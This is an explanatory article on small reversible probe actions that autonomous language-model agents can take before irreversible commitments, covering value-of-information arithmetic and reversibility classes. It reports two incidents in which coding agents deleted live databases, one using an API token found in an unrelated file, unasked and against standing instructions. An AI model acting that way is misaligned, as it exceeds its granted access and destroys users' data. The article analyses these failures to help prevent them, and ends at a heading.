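# Small reversible probe actions before large commitments in autonomous agents

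## What a probe action is and why agents need one

A probe action, or probe, is a small, low-stakes step that an agent takes mainly to learn whether a larger action is right before taking it. The larger action is called the commitment, and its main effects are hard or impossible to reverse. For example, a person might send one dollar to a new account number before sending the deposit on a house, or an engineer might have a program list the files it would delete before letting it delete them. Engineers and payment clerks have used probes for decades, but the practice matters more now because people let programs built on language models change databases, move money and send messages with nobody watching each step.

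### Where a probe fits

A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop. On each turn, the model receives an observation, a text containing the task, any standing rules and the results of everything done so far. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request such as a shell command, a database query or a message to another company's servers. Nothing outside the model changes until the surrounding software reads the request and executes it. The software then adds the output to the text for the next turn. A long task can take hundreds of turns.

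After a model proposes an action, the action exists only as text until the surrounding software executes it, which happens immediately unless someone has built in a stop. A probe comes between the proposal and the execution. When the action is a deletion, for example, the model can first use a separate turn to request something smaller, read the result, and then go ahead, change the plan or drop it. The software can also probe automatically, for instance by running every proposed deletion as a preview and giving the preview to the model.

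A dry run is a preview that reports what an action would do without doing it. The file-copying program rsync, for example, has an option that lists the files it would overwrite or remove without changing them. A test transaction is a real payment or operation of trivial size. An agent that owes a new supplier 40,000 dollars might first send one dollar and wait for the supplier to confirm that it arrived. A canary is a real change that the agent applies to a small share of machines, users or records and monitors before extending it. An agent with 50,000 product prices to change could change fifty, then open the shop's pages to check whether they look right.

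Thinking for longer cannot replace any of these, because it works only with what is already in the text. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) gives the example of a Rubik's cube behind an interface that shows one face at a time. The agent may reason correctly about that face, but the next move still depends on stickers it cannot see.

Asking a human moves the decision to someone who may know more, but who may also be looking at the same incomplete information. A manager can approve "delete volume 3d2c42fb" without learning what the volume contains. A probe produces new evidence, which the agent can pass to the manager. Backups are worth having because they make mistakes less damaging, but they do not reveal that an action is a mistake. A backup is also untested until somebody has restored data from it.

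### Acting in order to learn

The idea that some actions are for learning is older than language models. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fill rows. They called an action pragmatic if its main function is to bring the agent physically closer to a goal. An epistemic action improves the agent's thinking by uncovering information that is hidden or hard to compute mentally. Tetris is a demanding test case for epistemic actions because players have so little time that a wasted keystroke sets them back.

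Kirsh and Maglio found that Tetris players sometimes turn a piece to get information about it, not just to place it. When a shape has only begun to emerge at the top of the screen, turning it reveals its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting does. Players turned such shapes more often when the visible part left the shape's identity ambiguous. Turning a piece on the screen can also be quicker than imagining it turned. The physical turn takes about 100 milliseconds at best, while the mental one takes an estimated 800 to 1,200, though that estimate comes from a pilot test with three players.

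The behaviour closest to a probe came just before a drop, which sends a piece straight to the bottom and cannot be undone. Before about 1% of drops, players first slid the piece to the side wall and back, apparently counting squares to make sure it was over the right column. The slide has no pragmatic use because it moves the piece away from its target. Players used it for riskier drops. Experts dropped pieces from an average height of about 16 squares, but from about 20 after making the slide; for intermediate players the figures were 13 and 19. Kirsh and Maglio explain that from higher up, a player is more likely to misjudge the column and the check is less risky.

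They also drew a conclusion about the design of planning software. The slide leaves the board exactly as it was, so a planner that tracks only the board will count the moves as waste. To give them any value, it must also track what the player knows.

Researchers disagree about whether skilled players do more of this. *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* (Maglio and Kirsh, 1996) found that as people learned Tetris, a growing proportion of their moves were ones they later undid. *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise* (Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray, 2011) reached the opposite conclusion. The Tetris research therefore supports the claim that people act in order to learn, even under pressure, but it is weak evidence that a better agent will probe more. Kirsh and Maglio also grant that one keystroke can both gather information and advance the game. The definition of a probe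 needs the word "mainly" because a probe can serve both purposes too. For example, a test payment that arrives also pays the first dollar of the bill.

Liu and colleagues apply the distinction to language-model agents and divide epistemic actions into three modes. An acquisitive action fetches existing evidence that the agent lacks, as when a shopping agent opens another product page or asks the user what they meant. A transformative action changes the form of evidence the agent already has, for example by breaking a total into its parts. A probing action creates evidence that did not exist before. For example, in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory for text-based agents, an agent can test whether an unknown material conducts electricity by building a circuit with it.

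An agent about to delete 3,000 customer records could first look up which database it is connected to, sort the records by date of last purchase so that active customers stand out, or delete three records from a copy and see what breaks. Each of these is a probe action if the agent does it to help decide whether to delete the records, although Liu and colleagues use the word "probing" only for trials like the one on the copy.

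Their paper makes an argument and sketches a benchmark but reports no experiment. Its most useful point for practice is that an agent can estimate perfectly what a piece of information is worth and still be unable to get it, if its tools include no action that would produce it. Liu and colleagues call the tools and interfaces that make such actions possible "epistemic scaffolding". When an agent commits without checking, it is therefore worth finding out whether it lacked the means to check or had them and did not use them.

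### Two deleted databases

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to run their reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The fullest account is by PocketOS's founder, Crane, whose *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) describes an ordinary task that went wrong in a few steps.

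The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. This required an API token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without knowing that it could also delete disks. The agent sent Railway a single volumeDelete request with the volume's identifier, and no confirmation was required. Within nine seconds, the request had deleted the volume, which held the live production database that customers depended on.

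Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had no record of the drivers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway's account agrees on the main facts. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), confirms the request and that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. It also kept separate disaster backups off-site, and it used its own recovery process to restore the customer's data. Crane did not know for more than a day that the data could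 be recovered, and nothing suggests that the agent had counted on recovery.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether other environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. Futurism warns that Crane's story relies heavily on this explanation. The warning is fair, because a model composes such explanations afterwards and they may not match what produced the tool call. Even without the explanation, Crane's account of the events suggests that a check was missing, since it includes no lookup between finding the token and sending the request.

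One read-only request asking Railway which environment and service the volume belonged to would have exposed the mistake. The token allowed that request, since it gave both read and delete access to the whole account. The API documentation was also available. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same call, and in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee quoted the documentation's statement that the call permanently deletes the volume and all its data. A preview of the deletion would have been harder to get, because the API ran the call as soon as it arrived.

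The second case dates from 28 July 2026, according to *Incident 1676* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. Antipov (2026) reconstructs the steps in a Russian report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The title quotes the agent's admission that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame.

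The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through migrations, which are files of changes that run in order. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of that structure and lists the differences. To work out the structure that a folder of migrations produces, Prisma empties a scratch database, called the shadow database, and replays the migrations there. The agent gave the address of the production database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the production database and began rebuilding it from an out-of-date folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables and deleted the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools. Prisma did not recreate two of the tables, even empty, because the old migrations had never included them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

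This account starts from one pseudonymous Reddit post, so it is less well supported than the PocketOS story, for which there are versions from both the host and the customer. But Prisma itself documents the mechanism. The destructive command was a preview, which an agent or a person could easily run in order to be careful. Norman (2022), in *Improving Prisma Migrate DX with two new commands*, introduced `migrate diff` as "a read-only command" that writes nothing to the database under examination, but the command does write to the shadow database. A probe has to be harmless itself, and whoever runs it has to know what it affects.

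Here the quick check was to compare the address in the shadow-database option with the address of the live database, which takes almost no effort and doesn't require running anything. The agent had written the first address into the command and had been working in the database at the second. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explicitly warns against using the same address for both, because this might delete all the data. If any doubt remained, the agent also had the access to count the rows at the first address, and finding users and reviews there would have shown that it was not a scratch database.

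Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, instead calls such cases failures of tools and argues that dangerous commands should be removed because agents often ignore warnings. The new version of Prisma has no reset command and needs no shadow database. Madden has a product to promote, but the argument is good, because removing a command prevents its misuse even when an agent fails to check first. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the credentials from opening its own connection and running any command. The PocketOS agent did something close to that when it used a token it had found to bypass the protections on Railway's website.

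In both cases the agent treated a live database as disposable, even though it already had the access it needed to check with a simple lookup. Thinking longer would not have saved PocketOS, because a volume's identifier doesn't show what is on the disk. It might have been enough in the Prisma case, where the agent probably already had both addresses in its context.

Two publicized disasters are not enough to establish how often agents skip such checks, or how many harmless tool calls would also need checking to catch the harmful ones. An agent that stopped to investigate before each of several hundred calls would be slow and expensive, and its users would soon switch it off. Developers therefore need to decide first when a probe is worth making. They then need to decide how to probe, because a preview can itself wipe a database, and payments offer different chances to look ahead than software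 releases do. Finally, they need to get agents to probe habitually and measure whether they do. Written instructions alone were not enough at PocketOS, where the agent had already been told not to run destructive commands unless someone requested them.

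## When a probe is worth its cost

An agent should probe when it expects the probe to improve its decision by more than the probe costs. Decision theorists call that expected improvement the value of information. They calculate it by taking the best result the agent can expect if it probes first and subtracting the best result it can expect if it decides now.

### What information is worth

*Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*) argues that the value of information depends on the consequences of an event as well as its probability. Claude Shannon's measure of information depends only on probability. In Howard's example, if losing all your assets on the stock market is as likely as having whale steak for supper, news of either event contains the same amount of information by Shannon's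 measure, but an investor would pay much more for the news about the stock market.

Howard's main example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars, say) and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely. Without knowing either number, the company does best to bid $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its exact cost before bidding would raise expected profit by about $10,000. Learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by another $281,000, which is 27 times as much, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide. The rival bid is more valuable to know because the company can then win the contract by bidding just below it, whereas knowing its own cost only helps it avoid contracts that would lose money.

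No experiment can reveal more than a clairvoyant could, so no experiment is worth more than the value of clairvoyance. An agent can use this limit to rule out probes quickly. If complete certainty about an action would be worth only fifty cents, a probe that costs a dollar isn't worth making.

Researchers have started to apply the same reasoning to language-model agents, mostly to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. *Value of Information* (2026) argues for judging a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the final action, because uncertainty alone doesn't reflect the stakes. For example, an agent may be very unsure which of two file names its user would prefer, but lose almost nothing by guessing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) applies the same reasoning to questions in the middle of a long task, weighing the benefit of an answer against the interruption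 and delay.

### The break-even rule

Most of an agent's probes either pass or fail, which makes the calculation short. It needs six quantities:

- w is the chance that the action is wrong.
- L is the loss if the agent carries out a wrong action.
- c is the cost of the probe, including the time it takes.
- m is the false-pass rate, the share of wrong actions that pass the probe.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of right actions that fail it.
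- d is the cost of delaying a right action.

If someone investigates every failed probe and finds out whether the planned action was wrong, a failed probe stops a wrong action but only delays a right one.

If the agent goes straight ahead, its expected loss is wL. If it probes, it pays c every time. With probability wm the action is wrong but passes, and the agent loses L anyway. With probability (1 − w)f the action is right but fails, and the delay costs d. The total is c + wmL + (1 − w)fd. Probing is cheaper than going straight ahead when this total is smaller than wL, or, after rearranging, when

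w(1 − m)L > c + (1 − w)fd

The left side is the loss the probe is expected to prevent. The right side is the loss from running the probe plus the expected loss from its false alarms.

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices, with these illustrative figures. One payout in 500 would go to the wrong account, so w is 0.2%, and the company never recovers the money, so L is the whole payout. A test payment costs $1.50. It misses 10% of wrong accounts and fails for 1% of right ones, and each false alarm costs $20 in staff time and late payment. On a $50,000 payout, the test saves an expected 0.002 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $90, and costs $1.70, including about 20 cents for false alarms. The test breaks even at a payout of about $944, and below that the agent should pay without testing.

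A payout that passes the test has about a 0.02% chance of being wrong, down from 0.2% before the test. Out of a million payouts, 2,000 would be wrong, and 200 of those would pass, along with about 988,000 of the 998,000 correct ones.

These results depend heavily on m, the false-pass rate:

| False-pass rate m | Expected saving on a $50,000 payout | Break-even payout | Chance of error after a pass |
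|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 | $944 | 0.02% |
| 50% | $50 | $1,700 | 0.10% |
| 90% | $10 | $8,500 | 0.18% |
| 99% | $1 | $85,000 | 0.20% |

As m, the share of wrong payouts that pass the test, approaches 100%, the break-even payout grows without limit. On a $50,000 payout, the test saves less than the $1.70 it costs once m exceeds about 98.3%. At 99%, a pass is no evidence that the payout is right, because right payouts also pass 99% of the time. The remaining $1 of savings comes only from sending a random 1% of payouts to someone who investigates them properly.

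A test that works perfectly but checks the wrong thing can easily have a false-pass rate that high. If the agent checks only whether a bank accepts its one-dollar transfer, nearly every working account will pass, including a fraudster's.

The rule compares probing with going straight ahead, but an agent can often also hold every action until somebody has checked it fully. Doctors have the same three options when they choose between leaving a patient alone, testing, and treating without a test. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two probabilities of disease that separate these options. A test is worth doing only between the two, because the doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. If a wrong action stands for the disease and a full check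 stands for the treatment, the testing threshold given in Medical Algorithms' *Testing and test treatment thresholds* is the same as the break-even rule for a probe that costs nothing.

The payout example therefore also has an upper limit. Suppose a full check catches every wrong payout and costs $20 for each correct one. Above about $91,300, the company is better off fully checking every payout, because the few errors the test payment misses become too expensive. For a $50,000 payout, a full check would cost about $20 in expectation, while the test payment costs $1.70 and leaves about $10 of expected loss. The test is still better, but only by about $8, far less than the $90 saving calculated earlier. Its advantage is much larger where a full check is impossible or takes days.

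### Probes that cannot change the decision

Even an informative probe is worthless if the agent would do the same thing whatever it shows. A National Academies discussion of medical testing describes a patient whose probability of disease will be 0.98 if an exercise test is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. A doctor who treats any patient above 0.5 would treat this one either way, so the test can't help with that decision. An agent similarly wastes a dry run if it prints a list of 4,000 files and then deletes them without checking the list against anything.

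*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies this idea in a benchmark for agents that must get missing facts from a person. The benchmark measures the value of a hidden fact by how much worse the agent's plan could turn out if the fact stays unknown. It also includes control tasks in which knowing the fact would not change the best plan. An agent that asks about everything would look thorough on an ordinary test, but the control tasks show which of its questions were useless.

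The probe's result also has to arrive before the agent commits. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that when a planner can switch plans partway through a task, leaving room to switch lowers the expected cost only if the agent observes something before the irreversible outcome that changes the best way to continue. For example, an agent that sends a test payment at noon and the full amount at one o'clock gains nothing from the test if the supplier doesn't check its account until the next morning.

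A free observation can't hurt a decision maker acting alone, because they can ignore it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) restates this classical result and points out that it can fail when several parties interact. Traders, for instance, can be worse off if somebody announces an outcome before they trade. Other people can often see an agent's probes. If an agent places a small trial order before buying a supplier's whole stock, the supplier may guess that a large order will follow and raise the price. The agent should count any such reaction as part of c.

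### Repeated probes and copied mistakes

In the example, a wrong payout gets past one test payment 10% of the time. If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, only 1% of wrong payouts would get past both. The second test would then save a further $9 on a $50,000 payout, well above its cost of about $1.70. A third test would save only 90 cents, so the agent should stop at two.

But the errors of repeated probes are rarely independent. Suppose half of the wrong payouts that pass the first test would pass every repeat, because the account works and belongs to someone who will confirm that the money arrived. A second test then saves less than $5, and 5% of wrong payouts will still get through however often the agent repeats the test.

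In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of sources with correlated errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent sources, and that this number often has a remarkably low limit. If n estimates are equally precise and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, they are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. When ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of estimates is worth no more than two independent ones. An agent that can run another probe should therefore usually choose a different kind. After a test payment, for example, it might call the supplier on a number from an old contract.

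Correlation between the actions themselves, by contrast, makes a probe more valuable. Suppose an agent has 200 refunds of $300 to send. Each is far below the break-even amount of $944, and testing one would cost $1.70 but save only 54 cents on average. But the agent fills in all 200 account numbers from the same spreadsheet, and if it has read the wrong column, every refund will go to the wrong account. L is then $60,000, and if the chance of that mistake is 0.2%, a single test saves $108 on average.

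Agents often repeat mistakes this way, because a program that handles one record wrongly will usually handle the next one wrongly for the same reason. *The Value of Information in Portfolio Problems with Dependent Projects* describes the same effect in investment, where learning about one project gives information about related ones. But the larger L applies only to the shared mistake. One successful refund is little evidence about whether customer 143's account number contains a typing error, and how many records an agent would have to try to find such errors is a question of sample size.

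### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Sometimes an agent can learn what it needs just by waiting. Economists first studied this with land. A government can preserve a forest today and clear it next year, but it can't do the reverse. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry the same year showed that this asymmetry gives waiting a value of its own when people expect to learn more about what the forest is worth. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

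In a two-period example, an agent that manages a company's storage finds an old archive that costs $300 a month to keep. There is a 10% chance that auditors will ask for it at the start of next month, and the company will lose $5,000 if it can't produce the archive. After next month, nobody will need it.

If the agent deletes the archive now, it saves $600 in storage over the two months but has an expected loss of $500, for an average gain of $100. Keeping the archive for both months gains nothing. An agent that considers only these two options will delete the archive. But it can also pay for one more month and see whether the auditors ask. Nine times out of ten they won't, and the agent can then delete the archive and save $300. If they do ask, it keeps the archive and avoids the $5,000 loss. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of $270, which is $170 more than deleting now.

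This result depends on the deletion being irreversible and on the agent possibly learning more by waiting. If the agent could restore the archive for free, it should delete it immediately and restore it if the auditors asked, for an average gain of $570. If the agent would learn nothing new by next month, waiting would only cost it a month's storage fees.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct a calculation that ignores the chance to learn by treating quasi-option value as a tax on the irreversible action. The chance to learn raises the value of keeping the archive for now from $0 to $270, so deleting it incurs a $270 tax, which turns the $100 gain from deletion into a $170 loss. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the improvement over the best immediate decision, which here is $170. The agent should wait under either definition.

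An agent should sometimes take an irreversible action without waiting. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which people should then weigh against its costs as usual. If the chance of an audit were 2%, deleting the archive now would gain $500 on average, while waiting would gain only $294. Quasi-option value is also not always large. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica where quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Similarly, a company might improve its agent's decisions more by working out what its archives are worth than by refining the theory of when to wait.

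People seem to choose less irreversible positions when they expect better information later. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, gave subjects investment choices and found strong support for this effect, which Henry had predicted.

A probe can make waiting unnecessary. If the agent could find out today whether an audit is coming, for instance by searching the finance department's calendar, its expected gain would be $540 minus the cost of the search. That is up to $270 better than waiting a month to find out. Agents work quickly and can often access a lot of information, so they should often be able to probe instead of waiting.

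Some facts can be learned only by starting the irreversible action. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where nobody can be sure how much there is without drilling exploratory wells. Dependent learning strengthens the case for doing some of the action now, which is the reasoning behind a canary release. For example, an agent may be able to learn how customers will react to a new price only by charging it to some of them.

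How much of the action to take depends on how quickly the information accumulates. If fifty price changes reveal nearly everything that 5,000 would, the agent should stop at fifty and check the results. Fisher and Hanemann believe that many development decisions differ from the oil wells, because people can get the information they need without developing anything. Biologists can study a forest's plants without felling any trees, and the PocketOS agent could have checked what was on the volume without deleting anything.

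### Estimates or fixed thresholds

An agent can usually find or approximate most of the quantities in the break-even rule. The invoice shows the amount at stake, and the bank publishes its transfer fee. The agent will have more difficulty with w and m, and its estimates of both need to be calibrated. For example, about 1% of the actions it gives a 1% chance of being wrong should turn out to be wrong.

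Past records are of limited help because serious mistakes are rare. If one payout in 500 is wrong, a log of 1,000 payouts has about a one-in-seven chance of containing no mistakes. The false-pass rate is even harder to observe. In the example, a wrong payout passes the test about once in 5,000 payouts, and the company may not notice when it does. Developers who want to know m will probably have to plant wrong account numbers and count how many the test catches.

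Rough estimates are often good enough. For a $50,000 payout, the agent could underestimate w by a factor of fifty and still choose the test under the rule. Close to the break-even point, a small error in w can change the decision, but the wrong decision loses little money. For example, an agent that skips the test on a $1,200 payout loses 46 cents on average.

The main danger is an agent that is confidently wrong. If it sets w to zero, no loss is large enough to justify a probe. If the PocketOS agent did believe that its deletion would affect only staging, a check would have seemed pointless to it. More careful arithmetic can't fix this, because the agent's initial estimate is wrong. Calibrate-Then-Act is a training method that is meant to improve these estimates.

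The alternative is a fixed rule, such as "always send a test payment above $1,000". Medicine has partly adopted this approach, because a full decision analysis takes too long at the bedside. As *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* explains, Pauker and Kassirer's method lets somebody work out the threshold beforehand, so the doctor only has to judge how likely the disease is. A fixed payment rule removes the need to judge probability as well. The payment software can enforce it without consulting the model, so an overconfident agent can't skip the test. An auditor can also quickly check whether the company followed the rule.

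A fixed rule does not account for what makes one payment riskier than another. Suppose w, the chance that a payment is wrong, is 5% when the supplier has just emailed new bank details. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even payout falls to about $38. For a supplier the company has paid monthly for years, w might be 0.01%, and the break-even payout rises to about $18,900. A rule set at $1,000 would let a $500 payment go to the new account without a test that would save $22.50 on average. It would also require a test on every $5,000 payment to the old supplier, though each test would cost $1.70 and save only 45 cents on average. The 200 refunds of $300 would go through untested unless the limit applied to the whole batch.

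A few fixed rules can recover much of this loss. The company could require a test for every new or changed account, every batch above $1,000 in total, and every single payment above $19,000 to an established supplier. These rules use facts that software can look up, so they don't depend on the agent's confidence. The agent could add other tests where it sees a reason, but it should not be able to waive the required ones, because an unnecessary test costs less than two dollars and wrongly skipping a test could lose the whole payment.

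## Telling whether an action can be undone

The loss L in the break-even rule depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the wrong action. An agent that gives a file the wrong name can easily change it back, but if it emails the file to the wrong customer, it can't undo the disclosure once the customer has read it. Software can't determine from a tool's name whether an action can be undone, because the same action can be easy to undo in one setting and impossible in another.

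### The same action in different settings

The PocketOS deletion would have been easy to undo if the agent had made it on Railway's website. Railway could still undo it after the API call, but the agent could not.

Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) lists three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The agent must already have the authority to write the old state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, a log of changes to customers' addresses keeps the old address, but an agent that can't edit the address book can't restore it. Even an agent that can edit the address book can't recall a parcel that a courier has already delivered to the new address.

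Many actions can also be undone only for a limited time. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command line that accepts ordinary language, proposes that online services return an "undo context" with each reply, giving instructions for undoing the action and a deadline. If a travel site books a hotel that can be cancelled within 24 hours and a flight that can be cancelled within two hours, the combined reply would give the agent two hours. The paper also points out that a service might undo an action without refunding the payment for it. Payment systems have their own rules on reversal.

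Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on details that an agent would rarely think to check. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and then reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. If the page had saved the draft to the browser's local storage after every edit, the draft survived in all three. The browsers were run in different ways, so the results don't compare them fairly, but they do show that closing a tab is easier to undo in some cases than in others.

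### Undoing can destroy later work

Restoring even a perfect copy of an earlier state can erase changes that somebody else has made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files. An agent edited a file, a second writer edited another paragraph, and the researchers then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work every time. A cautious procedure, which restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, left both edits in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge also had to leave the problem for a person.

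In the tests on Git, a program that tracks versions of files as a chain of commits, the command to step back one commit normally undid the agent's commit and restored everything the researchers measured. But if a colleague had added a commit in the meantime, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the chain and left the agent's in place. In the middle of a merge, the command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

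In a third set of tests, on the database program SQLite, an agent created a table and another writer later added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change left the database looking as it had at the start, but also deleted the new row. A check that only compared the database before and after would have reported a successful recovery. A safer undo changed a value back only if it was still the one the agent had written, so it never overwrote a later correction.

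These were small tests on artificial files, and the edits were made one after another, so the tests don't show what happens when two people write at the same time. They still disprove the assumption that an undo command makes an action safe. They also suggest that an action becomes harder to undo as other people build on it. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of installing a software package. Once someone installs a second package that depends on it, removing only the first leaves the system inconsistent. An agent that relies on undoing its mistakes should therefore check for them immediately after acting.

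### Five levels of recovery

Waghmare and Sufi turn these conditions into a scale called Reversibility Classes. The examples below come from their list of tools.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Show the changes selected for the next Git commit | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen | Make a Git commit | Act, then notify |
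| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost | Create a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clear the selection for the next Git commit | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Run a query that changes a database | Never act without explicit authorization |

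Each tool starts with the class of the worst thing it can do. A tool that can run any database query could delete every record, so it starts at R4. Rules can then lower the class for particular arguments, for example when a file-editing tool runs in preview mode. The software applies the first rule that matches, and a call with missing or unexpected arguments keeps the higher class. A tool the software doesn't recognize counts as R4.

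A rule should match forms known to be safe, because the absence of dangerous words proves little. A query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. A company can lower the class of some actions by saving the earlier state first, for example by copying a private file before editing it. If the software can't confirm that the copy exists, the action goes back to its original class. A copy can't lower the class of a message or a payment, because restoring it doesn't undo effects outside the company.

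*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies a similar scale to the different problem of what an agent should do when its user changes their mind halfway through a task. Its four classes are idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. None is equivalent to R3, so an action that only a support team could reverse has to go into one of these four.

The two scales also differ on email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Which classification is better depends on the email, since a correction repairs most of the harm from a wrong meeting time but none of the harm from a leaked list of salaries. A company that wants one rule for all email should choose R4, because treating a leak as compensable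 does more harm than treating a correctable email as R4.

Zhai and colleagues describe "idempotent" actions as ones that change nothing, such as reading a file, but their formula only requires that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a volume also satisfies the formula, since the second deletion has nothing left to delete. Developers looking for harmless actions should use the description, not the formula.

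The paper's main theoretical claim is that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, no planning method can avoid having to compensate for it. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the user. Both results follow directly from the definitions. The paper also calculates a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and uses it to derive a minimum number of actions that are neither for a task of a given length. That minimum holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with eight harmless tools and two dangerous ones might finish a task without using the dangerous ones.

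The classes proved useful in the paper's experiment, which included 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3. When a user revised a request, one method undid the work only as far back as the first conflicting action that wasn't fully reversible. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.17 for starting over, and discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions instead of 11.41. But the tools were simulated and already labeled with their classes, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone can classify real tools correctly.

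### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi drafted AI-assisted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools. They put 333 of the tools in R0. The other 203 can change something, and 115 of those are in R4. These figures count tools and don't measure how often agents use each one.

MCP lets a tool's maker attach hints about whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy something and whether it deals with the outside world. The MCP specification warns that software should not trust hints from an untrusted source. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other tool that deals with the outside world became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. No combination of hints produces R2, because none of the hints covers compensation.

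The researchers found comparable hints for 481 tools, and the converted class differed from their own label for 118 of them, or about a quarter. The hints were stricter for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. If an agent has to ask before any action in R2 or above, using the hints instead of the labels changes whether it asks for 61 tools. It would start asking for 41 of them and stop asking for the other 20, ten of which are marked read-only in the hints and irreversible in the registry. The comparison doesn't show which source is wrong, since the labels are themselves drafts.

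A human review gives some idea of how uncertain those drafts are. Sufi rated 148 of the tools and matched the registry on 75, giving a higher class to 67 and a lower one to six. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry put in R0 or R4, the ends of the scale, but for only 17 of the 80 in between. Sufi kept only one of the registry's 31 R1 tools in R1, the class that lets an agent act first and notify someone later.

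This is weak evidence about how well people would agree, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong. It rated a browser search tool as harmless, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi say the review does not measure independent agreement. The software also passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks only confirm that the software follows them.

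The disagreements arose partly from different assumptions about whether outsiders could see the result and who could carry out the recovery. A tool's label can't settle either question, because the answers vary between companies. An agent can often find the answers by probing the undo. For example, it could restore one file from the backup before editing a thousand, or create and delete a scratch table before relying on its permission to delete real ones.

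### How often a gate would stop an agent

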